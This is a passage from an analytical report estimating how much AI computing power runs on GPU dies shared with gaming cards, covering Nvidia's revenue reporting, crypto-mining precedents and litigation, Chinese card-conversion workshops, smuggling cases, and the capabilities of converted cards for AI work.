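The change made the GB202 harder to track. Nvidia previously counted revenue from the RTX 5090 under Gaming and revenue from the workstation card under Professional Visualization. Both now fall under Edge Computing, so Nvidia could move many dies from one card to the other without outsiders seeing it in the accounts. The server edition presumably counts as Data Center revenue, along with millions of much more expensive chips.

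Mynavi News' *NVIDIA、8〜10月期は売上高倍増 フアン氏辞任後の初決算* (2026) attributes the latest growth in Nvidia's Edge Computing to workstations and "physical AI", meaning robots and similar machines. Andreadis (2026), in *NVIDIA's Q2 2027 financial report doesn't mention GeForce RTX or Gaming*, found no indication of gaming revenue in the August results. S&P Global (2026) gave a "Gaming" gross margin of 58.46% for that quarter, but since Nvidia no longer reports gaming separately, this must be an analysts' category or estimate.

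The old Gaming figure was also an unreliable measure of sales to gamers, because it sometimes included sales of cards to cryptocurrency miners. It did at least set an upper limit on what Nvidia earned from gaming cards, whoever bought them.

### A clue in the other set of accounts

Nvidia also splits the same revenue into Compute & Networking and Graphics. Tom's Hardware reports that Graphics brought in $9.8 billion in the quarter to October 2026, which is $1.6 billion more than Edge Computing. Both splits add up to the same total, so at least $1.6 billion of revenue must have counted as both Graphics and Data Center. The growth rates suggest that the gap a year earlier was only about $0.3 billion.

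Server cards built on graphics dies, such as the RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition, would fit that description well, as would some of Nvidia's software, including vGPU. If the whole $1.6 billion came from server cards at $8,500 each, Nvidia would have sold about 188,000 of them, with the combined capacity of about 95,000 H100s. The true number could be lower, because some of the $1.6 billion may have come from software, or higher, because $1.6 billion is only the minimum overlap. The overlap is one of the few public figures that might show shared dies reaching data centers, and it is growing quickly.

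### What Epoch AI counts

Epoch AI publishes the most detailed public estimates of total AI computing power. Its database covers accelerators from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer. According to Epoch AI's methodology, these companies sold more than 10 million H100-equivalents in 2025, bringing the cumulative total to about 20 million. *Estimating the costs of AI chip production*, also from Epoch AI, attributes over 60% of total AI computing power to Nvidia.

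Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates Nvidia's chip sales from its data-center computing revenue. It estimates how much of that revenue came from each chip model and divides by an estimated price. It then converts the count for each model into H100-equivalents by comparing 8-bit speeds without sparsity. It reports that most of its 90% confidence intervals span a factor of about two.

Epoch's estimates are fairly close to Nvidia's own figures, given that they are based largely on press reports and analysts' prices. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs, the generation that includes the H100, and 3 million Blackwell GPUs by October 2025, excluding China. Epoch's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million, so its Blackwell estimate is about 15% too low.

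Epoch's estimates mostly omit shared dies. Epoch deliberately leaves out gaming cards, though it notes that some AI practitioners use them. Its AMD estimates cover only the Instinct accelerators, and it rounds sales of the L40, a server card that uses the AD102 die, down to zero.

The L40's revenue still counts toward Nvidia's data-center total, so Epoch's model converts it into H100s that Nvidia never sold. Epoch mentions an analyst's forecast of $2 billion to $3 billion in L40 sales for 2023. At Epoch's average H100 price for that year, about $30,700, those sales would add 65,000 to 98,000 H100s to the estimate, a small error next to 4 million Hopper GPUs. The GB202 server cards probably distort the Blackwell estimates in the same way, because they are not on Epoch's list of GPU models either.

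The omission of gaming cards could matter more. Epoch argues that data centers have brought in close to 90% of Nvidia's revenue in recent years, and that chips from its other businesses are less suitable for major AI work. The second point is a good one because an RTX 5090 has less than half the memory of an H100 and lacks NVLink, the fast connection that lets Nvidia's data-center GPUs work together on a large model.

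Revenue is a poor guide to computing power, however, because gaming cards are cheap for their speed. At launch, an RTX 5090 cost about $4,700 per H100-equivalent. Huang's figures of 4 million Hopper GPUs and $100 billion in revenue imply about $25,000 for an H100, and Epoch's prices for the Blackwell chips in Nvidia's GB200 systems imply roughly $13,000 to $17,000 per H100-equivalent. A dollar therefore bought about three to five times as much rated computing power in gaming cards as in data-center chips, so a gaming business with a tenth of Nvidia's revenue could produce far more than a tenth of its computing power.

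Later work based on Epoch's data has the same gap. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, leaving 4.5 million untraced. Neither group includes RTX 5090s that run AI in server rooms.

### Shipment counts and the Steam survey

Market-research firms such as Jon Peddie Research estimate how many graphics cards each chip designer ships per quarter. These estimates would help check the revenue arithmetic, since many cheap cards and a few expensive ones can bring in the same amount, but they don't separate cards by die or by whether they end up in a gaming PC or a server.

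Nvidia does not publish sales of individual gaming products, so TweakTown's *NVIDIA's GeForce RTX and RTX AI PC revenue hits $4.3 billion* used the Steam Hardware Survey. Each month Valve, which runs the Steam game store, invites a sample of its users to share what hardware they have. In late 2025 the survey suggested that the RTX 5070, a much cheaper card with a different die, was the most popular of the current generation.

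One could use the Steam survey to estimate how many RTX 5090s gamers own. Valve reported 132 million monthly Steam users in 2021. If that number still held, each 0.1% of the survey would represent about 132,000 cards. Subtracting the total from estimated shipments would give the number of cards that are not in Steam users' computers.

The remainder would be an unreliable measure of AI use. It would include unsold cards, broken cards, cards owned by people who don't use Steam, and gaming cards that workshops in China had rebuilt for servers. It would also include the errors in both estimates, which could easily exceed the number of cards running AI. And some owners use one card for both games and AI, so a card in the survey may also be available to AI developers.

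### How much AI computing could rest on shared dies

A rough calculation shows why the answer is so uncertain. Nvidia earned about $4.3 billion from Gaming in each of the two quarters to October 2025, or about $17 billion at an annual rate. If all of it came from RTX 5090s and Nvidia received the full $1,999 for each, it would have sold about 8.5 million cards, with a combined capacity of 3.6 million H100-equivalents. At $1,000 per card, both numbers would double.

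The table compares these amounts with the 10 million H100-equivalents that Epoch estimates for 2025. Each percentage is the gaming cards' share of all AI computing capacity sold that year, including the gaming cards that run AI.

| Share of gaming cards used for AI | Nvidia receives $1,999 per card | Nvidia receives $1,000 per card |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| 5% | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| 10% | 3.5% | 6.7% |
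| 25% | 8% | 15% |
| 100% | 26% | 42% |

These figures are scenarios, not strict limits. Most gaming revenue came from products other than the RTX 5090, including laptops and cards with smaller dies, and some of those dies never go into data-center accelerators. That lowers the true share. Including professional and server cards, and older gaming cards still in use, would raise it.

The bottom row is very unrealistic, since millions of people buy gaming cards to play games. Based on the evidence above, my best guess is that the actual figure is a few percent of AI capacity, but no published figure supports a firm upper bound close to that low.

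Nvidia knows how many dies went into each product and could publish that number, but has not. Probably nobody knows how many of the gaming cards run AI.

### Shared dies from other designers

Nvidia's competitors also sell the same die in both gaming and data-center cards. AMD uses its Navi 32 die in the Radeon RX 7800 XT gaming card and the Radeon PRO V710, a server card that Microsoft rents out through its Azure cloud. Intel used its ACM-G10 die in the Arc A770 gaming card and the Data Center GPU Flex 170. Moore Threads, a Chinese GPU designer, used its Chunxiao chip in the MTT S80 for gamers and the MTT S3000 for servers, both launched in 2022. Epoch's database doesn't include Moore Threads, so the estimates leave out its server cards as well as its gaming cards.

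The industry is not clearly moving towards or away from shared dies. Nvidia has sold its top gaming die in server cards for three generations running (GA102, AD102 and GB202), while keeping separate dies for its most powerful accelerators. AMD said in 2024 that it would merge its gaming and data-center architectures, but that does not commit it to sharing dies. It has also stopped competing in the market for the most expensive gaming cards, at least for now. *Ever more complex GPUs* (Guillaume, 2025) gives the area of AMD's top gaming GPU as 350 square millimetres, down from 529 in the previous generation, although the transistor count fell by only 7%.

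## Gaming GPUs bought by cryptocurrency miners

Cryptocurrency miners have bought gaming cards on a large scale before. Some cryptocurrencies, such as Ether, gave new coins to miners who solved a numerical puzzle by trial and error, which GPUs do quickly because they can try many answers at once. Miners wanted the most speed per dollar, and gaming cards offered more than professional cards.

Bitcoin miners drove some AMD cards to three times their usual price in 2013, then stopped buying when Bitcoin's price collapsed. When Ether's price soared in 2017, investors therefore wanted to know how much of Nvidia's growth depended on miners.

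In May 2017, Nvidia introduced separate mining cards without video functions. One was the P106-100, which used the same GP106 die as the GTX 1060 gaming card. Nvidia counted revenue from the mining cards under OEM, but it counted all GeForce revenue under Gaming, including revenue from GTX 1060s bought to mine Ether.

### The SEC order

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what listed companies tell investors, took action against Nvidia in May 2022. The SEC's *In the Matter of NVIDIA Corporation* (2022) covers the second and third quarters of Nvidia's fiscal year 2018, roughly May to October 2017. Gaming revenue rose 52% from a year earlier in the second quarter and 25% in the third.

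The SEC found that Nvidia had information indicating that mining was a significant factor in this growth. Sales staff, particularly in China, had reported large increases in demand from miners. Nvidia could not track which individual gaming cards miners had bought, but its staff's estimates also indicated that mining was a significant factor.

Nvidia left mining's contribution to Gaming's growth out of its reports for both quarters. It did disclose that mining had boosted OEM sales, which the SEC considered misleading because it gave the impression that mining had little effect on Gaming. Nvidia first named mining as a significant factor in Gaming's growth in its annual report of February 2018.

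Nvidia agreed to pay $5.5 million without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The SEC didn't have to show that Nvidia meant to deceive anyone, because negligence is enough for the violations it found. The order contains no estimate of how many gaming cards miners bought.

### Estimating mining sales from the blockchain

Shareholders who sued Nvidia produced an estimate using public data from the cryptocurrency networks. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, describes their method in *E. Ohman J:or Fonder AB v. NVIDIA Corp* (2023).

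The starting point is the hashrate, the number of guesses that all the miners on a network make per second. A network adjusts the difficulty of its puzzle to keep solutions coming at a steady pace, and it records both the difficulty and the solutions on a public ledger, the blockchain. Anyone can therefore calculate:

Hashrate = average guesses needed per solution ÷ average seconds between solutions

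Suppose a solution takes 3,000 trillion guesses on average and the network finds one every 15 seconds. Its hashrate is then 200 trillion guesses per second. If a typical card makes 20 million guesses per second, the network has the equivalent of 10 million cards.

The shareholders hired Prysm Group, an economic consulting firm, which in effect calculated:

Nvidia's mining revenue = (added hashrate ÷ hashrate per card) × Nvidia's market share × revenue per card

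Prysm measured how much hashrate the three most popular GPU-mined networks added from each quarter's peak to the next. It divided that increase by the hashrate of a GTX 1060, which gave at least 16.9 million cards. Prysm put Nvidia's share of the mining market at 69%, or about 11.7 million cards. It estimated the revenue per card as the GTX 1060's recommended retail price minus a third for retailers' markup.

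Prysm estimated that Nvidia earned $1,728 million from cryptocurrency miners between May 2017 and July 2018. Nvidia had reported $602 million from its mining cards in that period, so Prysm attributed the other $1,126 million to gaming cards.

| Period | Mining cards, reported by Nvidia | Gaming cards bought by miners, estimated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–July 2017 | $150 million | $199 million | $349 million |
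| August–October 2017 | $70 million | $229 million | $299 million |
| November 2017–January 2018 | $75 million | $466 million | $541 million |
| February–July 2018 | $307 million | $232 million | $539 million |
| Whole period | $602 million | $1,126 million | $1,728 million |

These figures fit the SEC's findings. If miners bought very few gaming cards a year earlier, their purchases would account for about half of Gaming's growth in the first quarter of the table and nearly three-quarters in the second.

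In August 2017, Jensen Huang told analysts that Nvidia served "the large majority of the cryptocurrency demand" with its specialized product, according to the transcript in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *In re NVIDIA Corporation Securities Litigation* (2026). He added that some small miners were buying GeForce cards. His account is hard to reconcile with Prysm's estimate that the specialized mining cards brought in only 43% of that quarter's mining revenue.

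RBC Capital Markets, an investment bank with no connection to the shareholders, estimated Nvidia's mining revenue at $1.95 billion from February 2017 to July 2018, $1.35 billion more than Nvidia had reported. The Ninth Circuit reduced this gap in proportion to Prysm's shorter period and got $1.125 billion, almost exactly Prysm's figure. This adjustment assumes that miners bought equally in every quarter, but RBC's extra quarter came before most of the rise in Ether's price, so the match is weaker evidence than it appears. Without the adjustment, RBC's gap is still only about 20% larger than Prysm's.

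### Objections to the estimate

Nvidia argued that the method was unreliable. It objected that the shareholders had not explained in their first complaint where the hashrate data came from, which GPUs Prysm had considered or how much of the mining ran on chips built only for mining. The shareholders answered some of these points in their amended complaint. The Digital Chamber (2024), a cryptocurrency industry group, backed Nvidia and called Prysm's assumptions about the industry unsupported.

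The market share estimate was a particular weakness. Prysm first assumed that Nvidia had the same share of the mining market as of the gaming market. After the trial court criticised this, the shareholders substituted an estimate from Jon Peddie Research. Judge Sanchez, who dissented from the appeals court's decision, pointed out that the revenue total had not changed. He also objected that Jon Peddie Research used a proprietary model and covered only two quarters. By the majority's dating, those quarters ended in January 2017, before the boom began.

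Another problem is that hashrate measures use, not sales. If people who already owned gaming cards began mining with them at night, the hashrate would rise without Nvidia selling anything. Huang said in August 2018 that it was hard to say why gamers had bought their cards, because many could mine while they slept. Hashrate can also understate sales, because miners who replaced worn-out cards with identical new ones added to Nvidia's sales without raising the hashrate.

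If Nvidia's market share were 50% instead of 69%, its total mining revenue would be about $1,250 million, and the part from gaming cards would fall from $1,126 million to about $650 million. Its share would have to be as low as 24% for the reported $602 million to account for all of its mining revenue. Prysm's exact figure is therefore doubtful, but its conclusion that miners bought a large number of gaming cards could hold despite a large error.

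An internal Nvidia slide from September 2017 gives some support to each side. It estimates sales to miners in China:

| Period | GeForce cards | Mining cards | GeForce share |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | 100,000 | 271,884 | 27% |
| April–July 2017 | 840,000 | 485,878 | 63% |

Judge Sanchez thought the July figures showed a trend of miners moving to the mining cards, as Nvidia's executives had said. The majority replied that one month of data from one country could not establish a trend, and that Prysm's worldwide estimate for the next quarter put gaming cards ahead by more than three to one. Nvidia told the court that the shareholders had not explained how its staff arrived at the slide's numbers.

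### What Nvidia could see

The shareholders also relied on former employees, whose accounts suggest that sales records further down the supply chain could have revealed much more than a foundry count. A former account manager in China recalled mining companies ordering 50,000 or 100,000 GeForce cards at a time from Nvidia's partners, far more than gamers buy. Another slide in the China presentation listed ten large mining companies, with contact details and forecasts of how many cards they would need each month.

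The account manager also alleged that Nvidia could use GeForce Experience, a program supplied with its gaming cards, to detect cards that were mining. This doesn't necessarily contradict the SEC's finding that Nvidia could not track individual purchases, since data on how some cards were used doesn't show who bought them. The program ran only on Windows, and a mining company could use Linux or not install it. No trial has tested the allegation.

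### Where the suit stands

The trial court dismissed the suit in 2021, but the appeals court revived the claims against Nvidia and Huang in 2023. At that stage, judges must assume that a complaint's plausible factual allegations are true, so the majority decided only that the case could go ahead. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Nvidia's appeal but dismissed it in December 2024 without a ruling, according to Supreme Court Case Tracker's *NVIDIA Corporation, et al., Petitioners v. E. Ohman J:or Fonder AB*.

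In March 2026, the trial court allowed the shareholders to sue as a class. On 24 November 2026, the parties filed a proposed settlement of $290 million, most of which Nvidia's insurers will pay. The Block's *Nvidia agrees to $290 million settlement over crypto mining disclosures* (2026) reported that the settlement still needed the court's approval. Nvidia continues to deny wrongdoing, according to *Nvidia agrees to $290 million settlement over 2018 crypto mining GPU sales* from Tom's Hardware. If the court approves the settlement, there will be no trial to establish how many gaming cards miners bought.

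### Mining limits and mining-only cards

Ether's price rose sharply again in 2020 and 2021, and Nvidia tried a second time to separate the two markets. In February 2021, it announced that the driver for its new RTX 3060 gaming card would detect Ether mining and roughly halve its speed. Nvidia later extended the limit to newly made versions of most other gaming cards in that generation and labelled them "Lite Hash Rate".

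Nvidia also launched Cryptocurrency Mining Processors (CMPs), a line of mining cards without display outputs. It said the line would not reduce the supply to gamers because the dies had not met the standard for gaming cards. The CMP 90HX used the GA102, so Samsung's count of GA102 dies included those for gaming, servers and mining.

The limit was only partly effective. Within weeks of the RTX 3060's launch, Nvidia accidentally released a driver that removed it. Mining software developers recovered much of the lost speed during 2021 and nearly all of it by mid-2022. The limit also did not affect cards already sold or the mining of most other cryptocurrencies. It probably made the affected cards less attractive to Ether miners for about a year. In September 2022, Ethereum, the network behind Ether, stopped using mining, which did far more to end miners' demand for gaming cards.

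Miners had good reason to prefer an ordinary gaming card even at a similar price, because they could sell it to a gamer when mining stopped being profitable. A card without display sockets had little resale value. The low resale value suited Nvidia, since used gaming cards compete with new ones, but it made the mining line harder to sell.

A similar limit on AI would be harder to design. Games don't run the puzzle used to mine Ether, so Nvidia could slow mining without affecting them. But games use the tensor cores for DLSS, so limiting those cores to slow AI could also slow games.

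### Whether the same method could work for AI

Prysm could estimate mining sales without cooperation from Nvidia or the miners because miners must publish their solutions to get paid. AI developers don't have to publish their work, so they can train a model on gaming cards and keep both the model and the hardware secret. Even if they let people use the finished model, those users can't tell what hardware it runs on.

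| What the estimate needs | Mining in 2017–18 | AI on gaming cards |
|---|---|---|
| Total computing rate | Public, from the blockchain | No public record |
| Speed of one card | Easy to measure, because the puzzle is always the same | Varies with the model, the software and the card's memory |
| Hours of use | Already reflected in the hashrate | Anything from an hour a week to all day |
| Nvidia's share | Outside estimates | Outside estimates |

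A public total for AI would not be enough by itself, because two groups of developers could get very different amounts of useful work from the same number of RTX 5090s. The mining data had gaps too, since the hashrate did not show where the cards were or who had made them.

The end of the mining boom was also visible in Nvidia's accounts. In November 2018, Nvidia missed its revenue forecast and blamed unsold gaming cards left over from the collapse in mining. Its share price fell 28.5% in two trading days. A sudden fall in AI developers' demand for gaming cards might also show up in the accounts, but would be harder to identify now that Nvidia reports gaming together with workstations, cars and robots.

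In 2018, an analyst who knew how many gaming and mining cards Nvidia had made could have subtracted Prysm's figure of 11.7 million to estimate roughly how many were left for gamers. An analyst who knew exactly how many RTX 5090s Nvidia had made would still have no number to subtract for AI.

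## Gaming cards rebuilt for AI in China

Most AI developers who use gaming cards leave no public record of it. In China, however, workshops have been taking gaming cards apart and rebuilding them for servers since at least 2023, and journalists, hobbyists and US prosecutors have each seen parts of the trade. This report calls the rebuilt cards "converted cards". The evidence is enough to show how the trade works, but not how large it is.

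### The first workshops

In October 2023, the US government announced export limits that covered the RTX 4090, whose TPP was above the new threshold of 4,800. The limits took effect in November, so sellers had a few weeks to ship cards to China legally. Data Center Dynamics reported an industry belief that Nvidia prioritized sending AD102 GPUs and RTX 4090s to China before the ban, and that large Chinese cloud companies stockpiled as many Nvidia GPUs as they could. Such beliefs are much weaker evidence than shipping records.

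In November, a user of Tieba, a forum run by the Chinese company Baidu, visited a factory that was dismantling RTX 4090s. Photographs from the forum showed pallets of cards from Palit, Gainward and other brands, according to Tom's Hardware's *Sidestepping GPU ban, Chinese factories dismantle and transform Nvidia RTX 4090*. One picture showed several hundred Palit cards, according to Wccftech.

The factory reportedly received its cards before the ban. If so, the imports were legal. A converted RTX 4090 in a Chinese server therefore isn't proof of smuggling.

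A photograph of a pallet shows only the cards in one room on one day, so it doesn't establish how many the factory later converted. TechPowerUp's *Special Chinese Factories are Dismantling NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090 Graphics Cards* (2023) noted that careless work could ruin many GPUs and that nobody outside the factories knew how many survived.

Prices show that demand was strong, but little else. Tom's Hardware reported that the RTX 4090 was selling in China for over $2,700, while Wccftech reported prices close to $10,000. The higher figure may reflect a few extreme listings.

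### What conversion changes

Workshops remove the GPU and its memory chips from the gaming board and mount them on a more compact board. Some gaming versions of the RTX 4090 take up four slots in a computer. A converted card takes up two and has a blower, a fan that pushes hot air out of the back of the case, so four or more cards can sit side by side in a server. The workshops sell the empty boards and old coolers second-hand, sometimes for less than $50.

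Some workshops also double the memory to 48 gigabytes, the same amount as on the L40, without changing the die.

The next table shows which differences between an RTX 4090 and a server card remain after conversion.

| Difference from a server card | After conversion |
|---|---|
| Size | Removed |
| Cooling unsuited to a full server | Mostly removed, although the card still has its own fan |
| 24 GB of memory instead of 48 GB | Removed only in the 48 GB versions |
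| 128 enabled blocks instead of the L40's 142 | Remains |
| Half the tensor speed when 16-bit calculations use 32-bit totals | Probably remains |
| Power limit of 450 W instead of 300 W | Remains, unless the owner lowers it |
| No support for sharing between virtual machines | Remains |
| Driver licence that forbids most data-center use | Remains |

Maruccia reports in *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* that, according to a company spokesman, Nvidia provides no support or repairs for restricted products. So an owner whose converted card breaks has to rely on the workshop.

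Inspecting servers would not be a reliable way to count converted cards. Manli, MSI and AFOX sold a few RTX 4090s with blowers as ordinary products, so a compact card with a blower may not have been converted. Adding converted cards to Nvidia's RTX 4090 sales would also count the same dies twice, because those sales already include the gaming cards that were converted.

### One factory's output

Workers at one factory dismantled over 4,000 Nvidia gaming cards in December 2023, more than four times as many as in November, according to a *Financial Times* report of 10 January 2024 cited in TrendForce's *Chinese Companies Reportedly Disassembling NVIDIA Gaming Cards for AI Development* (2024). The buyers were mainly listed companies and small AI laboratories. Tom's Hardware's *Single Chinese factory reportedly repurposed over 4,000 Nvidia RTX gaming cards* adds that these buyers had not stockpiled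 enough accelerators before the October controls.

The newspaper's sources were factory managers and chip buyers, according to Data Center Dynamics, and the figure came from one manager. He could know his own factory's output, but he may have wanted to impress customers. His figure also covers all the Nvidia gaming cards his workers took apart. The RTX 4090 was the most popular, but some cards may have contained other dies, and some may not have worked afterwards.

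If all 4,000 were RTX 4090s and all survived, the factory's output for the month would have been:

4,000 × 5,285 ÷ 15,824 = about 1,340 H100-equivalents

At that rate, the factory would produce 48,000 cards a year, or about 16,000 H100-equivalents. The number of factories is unknown, but ten of the same size would produce about 160,000. That is less than 1% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates chip companies had sold by the end of 2025.

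The total is unlikely to be very large. To reach 10% of Epoch's figure in one year, workshops would have needed to convert about 6 million RTX 4090s. At the launch price of $1,599, those cards would have cost $9.6 billion, nearly as much as Nvidia's entire gaming revenue of $10.4 billion in the fiscal year to January 2024. Converted cards could still make up a larger share of the computing power available in China, where developers have had less access to accelerators, and especially in small laboratories there.

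The factories then had to decide whether to convert the RTX 4090 D, which Nvidia launched in China in December 2023. Nvidia had made it about 5% slower in games than the RTX 4090. The *Financial Times* reported that it might not be powerful enough to train large language models, the kind of AI model behind chatbots. One manager described the difference in performance as significant. At least one factory bought batches of the card to test.

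These doubts look exaggerated. The RTX 4090 D's TPP is only 11% lower than the RTX 4090's, so about 4,500 RTX 4090 Ds have the same combined TPP as 4,000 RTX 4090s. A developer who can train a model on the RTX 4090 could probably train it on the RTX 4090 D with a little more time or a few more cards.

### Idle cards in data centers

By 2025, some Chinese data centers had apparently bought too many RTX 4090 Ds with 48 gigabytes of memory. Tech-Critter reported that data centers were reselling these cards as if they were new. This evidence is third-hand, because Tech-Critter took the story from Tom's Hardware, which had taken it from DigiTimes Asia, a Taiwanese trade newspaper.

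According to Tech-Critter, a data center needs to use more than 70% of its capacity to make a profit, but actual use was below 20%. Owners would have needed years to recover the cost of the cards by renting them out. Some had bank loans to repay, and selling the cards brought in money sooner.

The report doesn't say how many cards there were, but it suggests that data centers found the RTX 4090 D useful enough to buy, despite the doubts of 2023. It also supports the view that the number of cards installed in data centers can be a poor guide to how much AI work they do. For example, 1,000 cards that are busy 20% of the time do the same work as 200 cards that are always busy.

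Some of the resold cards may have gone to gamers. Tech-Critter notes that the cards would need changes to appeal to ordinary consumers, because their blower coolers are noisy. A single AD102 die could therefore go from a gaming card to an AI server for a year, then back to a gaming PC.

### RTX 5090 conversions

In 2025, the workshops moved on to the RTX 5090. A creator on the Chinese video site Bilibili filmed a Shenzhen company he called "CT" converting the cards on a production line. Tom's Hardware's *RTX 5090s get ready to blow with AI-focused makeovers in China* describes stacks of boxed RTX 5090s from Zotac, Palit and Inno3D. Machines did much of the work, and the company tested each finished card for 24 hours.

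The presenter said that the company selected only the best dies, which would be a second round of binning, outside Nvidia's control. But the claim is also good advertising. The selected dies might run slightly faster or cooler, though they would have the same 170 blocks that Nvidia enables in every RTX 5090.

Up to eight of these cards fit in one server chassis. Eight RTX 5090s have a combined TPP equal to that of 3.4 H100s, and at 600 watts each they draw 4.8 kilowatts, excluding the rest of the server.

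Khan, in *A Huge Inventory Of GeForce RTX 5090 Is Getting Turned Into AI*, guessed that the company had probably converted thousands of RTX 5090s. TechRadar also used "thousands" in its headline, *Watch how Chinese are converting thousands of Geforce RTX 5090 cards*. Both articles appear to describe the same video, so they are not independent evidence of the number. The video is good evidence that one company could convert cards on an industrial scale, but it doesn't show how long the production line ran or how many other companies had one.

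The video is stronger evidence of illegal exports than the photographs from 2023. Nvidia launched the RTX 5090 in January 2025, more than a year after the limits took effect, so nobody in China could have stockpiled it beforehand. Unless somebody had an export licence, the full RTX 5090s in Shenzhen were probably smuggled.

Khan expected fewer conversions of Nvidia's next version for China, the RTX 5090 D V2, because of its limits on AI and its smaller memory. This seems likely as long as workshops can still get the full RTX 5090.

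### Smuggling cases

US prosecutors have brought several cases over Nvidia chips smuggled to China, and a few reportedly involve gaming cards. Court filings can include purchase orders, bank records and emails, which makes them more informative than a video. But they cover only the shipments investigators found, and an indictment contains allegations that a court has not yet tested.

In August 2025, prosecutors charged two people who ran ALX Solutions, a small California company. According to the US Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Complaint Alleging they Illegally Shipped to China*, the company made at least 21 shipments to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia, which smugglers commonly use to hide a final destination in China. It received no payment from the named recipients but received money from companies in Hong Kong and China, including $1 million from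 one of them in January 2024.

The department did not name the chips in its announcement, but it described one as designed for AI, which fits the H100. Manufacturing Digital's *Two Charged With Exporting NVIDIA AI Chips to China* reported that the shipments included H100s and RTX 4090s.

The department valued the exports at tens of millions of dollars, but their total computing power is hard to estimate without knowing the mix of products. If the total was $20 million, it would buy 800 H100s at $25,000 each or 10,000 RTX 4090s at $2,000 each. The 4090s would have a combined TPP equal to that of about 3,340 H100s.

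A much larger case followed on 1 October 2026, when the FBI's investigation led to the arrest of the owner of Earthmade Computer, another Californian company. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) accuses him of smuggling servers worth more than $300 million to China. Connor reported in *RTX 5090 and RTX 4090 GPUs named in alleged $300 million NVIDIA* (2026) that the case involved both gaming cards.

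Gaming cards may be only a small part of that total. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) lists the A100 and H100 among the chips and describes an order for 27 H100 servers at about $7.6 million, or about $281,000 per server. Eight RTX 5090s would cost about $32,000, even at $4,000 each.

Other large cases involve data-center accelerators. In November 2025, prosecutors charged four people over a scheme that allegedly sent batches of H100s and at least 50 H200s to China. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* covers a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion worth of technology. The indictment names the B200, H100 and H200, and alleges that the contractor helped set up dummy servers in December 2025 to deceive a US official who had come to inspect the real ones, which were already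 in China.

These cases suggest that accelerators make up most of the smuggling by value. They are weaker evidence about the number of cards, because gaming cards are worth less and investigators therefore have less reason to pursue them.

Chinese policy may also be reducing demand. Maruccia reported in November 2025 that the authorities had allegedly told Chinese technology companies to stop using foreign GPUs and rely on domestic accelerators. Large companies would find such an instruction hard to ignore, but a small laboratory with a few servers of converted cards might keep using them. The later smuggling cases don't show whether the policy worked, because much of the alleged activity took place before it.

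### Compared with an H100

The table compares the cards with the version of the H100 used in large AI clusters. Link speed is how fast one GPU can send data to another in the same server. The RTX cards send data through the server's ordinary PCIe slots, while the H100 uses NVLink.

| | RTX 4090 | RTX 4090, 48 GB version | RTX 5090 | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 24 GB | 48 GB | 32 GB | 80 GB |
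| Memory bandwidth | 1,008 GB/s | About 1,008 GB/s | 1,792 GB/s | 3,350 GB/s |
| Link speed in each direction | 32 GB/s | 32 GB/s | 64 GB/s | 450 GB/s |
| 16-bit speed with 32-bit totals, in trillions of operations per second | 165 | 165 | 210 | 989 |
| TPP | 5,285 | 5,285 | 6,704 | 15,824 |

The RTX 4090 has a third of the H100's TPP but only a sixth of its speed in 16-bit calculations with 32-bit accumulation. Its link speed is a fourteenth of the H100's. A conversion workshop can add memory but can't improve the other specifications in the table.

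The *Financial Times* raised both of these weaknesses in 2024. According to Data Center Dynamics' summary of the report, gaming chips are worse at the high-precision calculations used to train language models. AI Business wrote that slow connections might also keep them from working well in clusters. How much these weaknesses matter depends on the workload.

### Running a finished model

Running a trained model, known as inference, is the easiest AI work for a converted card. A language model writes one token at a time, which is a word or part of a word. Since the GPU has to read the whole model from memory for each token, the maximum speed for a single user is roughly:

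Tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ size of the model in memory

A model with 14 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter. The limit on generation speed is about 72 tokens per second on an RTX 4090, 128 on an RTX 5090 and 239 on an H100, all faster than a person can read.

The actual gap can be wider than the formula implies. In StorageReview's test, the H100 was 4.2 times as fast as the L40S, although it has only about 2.3 times the memory bandwidth. A converted RTX 4090 would probably be a little faster than the L40S because its memory is slightly faster.

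A card's memory determines which models it can run. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 35 gigabytes when compressed to 4 bits per parameter, which is too much for an ordinary RTX 4090 or an RTX 5090. It fits on a 48-gigabyte RTX 4090, which could generate up to 29 tokens per second.

Eight 48-gigabyte cards can hold the largest of DeepSeek's models from early 2025. The Chinese AI company released R1 for anyone to download in January 2025. Its 671 billion parameters take up about 336 gigabytes at 4 bits each. A server with eight 48-gigabyte cards has 384 gigabytes of memory, while one with eight ordinary RTX 4090s has only 192. Doubling the memory lets a small company run such a model on one server without changing the TPP.

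Slow links between the cards do little harm here if each card holds a different group of the model's layers, because a card then passes only a few kilobytes to the next one for each token.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further, for example to answer questions about a company's products. It takes far less computation than training from scratch, but it can require a lot of memory. A common training method uses about 16 bytes per parameter to store the parameter itself, the correction to it (called the gradient), and running averages of earlier corrections. A model with 13 billion parameters therefore needs 208 gigabytes, which requires nine RTX 4090s or three H100s, even before counting the training data.

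Developers can avoid most of this by leaving the original parameters unchanged and training a small set of additional ones. In *QLoRA* (2023), Dettmers and colleagues compressed a 65-billion-parameter model to 4 bits per parameter and fine-tuned it in this way on a single GPU with 48 gigabytes of memory. Their method suits the converted cards that have 48 gigabytes.

Another approach is to keep part of the data in the server's ordinary memory and move it to the GPUs when they need it. *Efficient Training on Multiple Consumer GPUs with RoundPipe* (2026) describes tests of a new training program on a server with eight RTX 4090s and 800 gigabytes of ordinary memory. At 16 bytes per parameter, the cards' 192 gigabytes could hold a model with 12 billion parameters, while the ordinary memory could hold one with 50 billion. The data has to travel through the PCIe slots at 32 gigabytes per second,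 so the program has to keep the GPUs busy during the transfers.

### Training a medium-sized model

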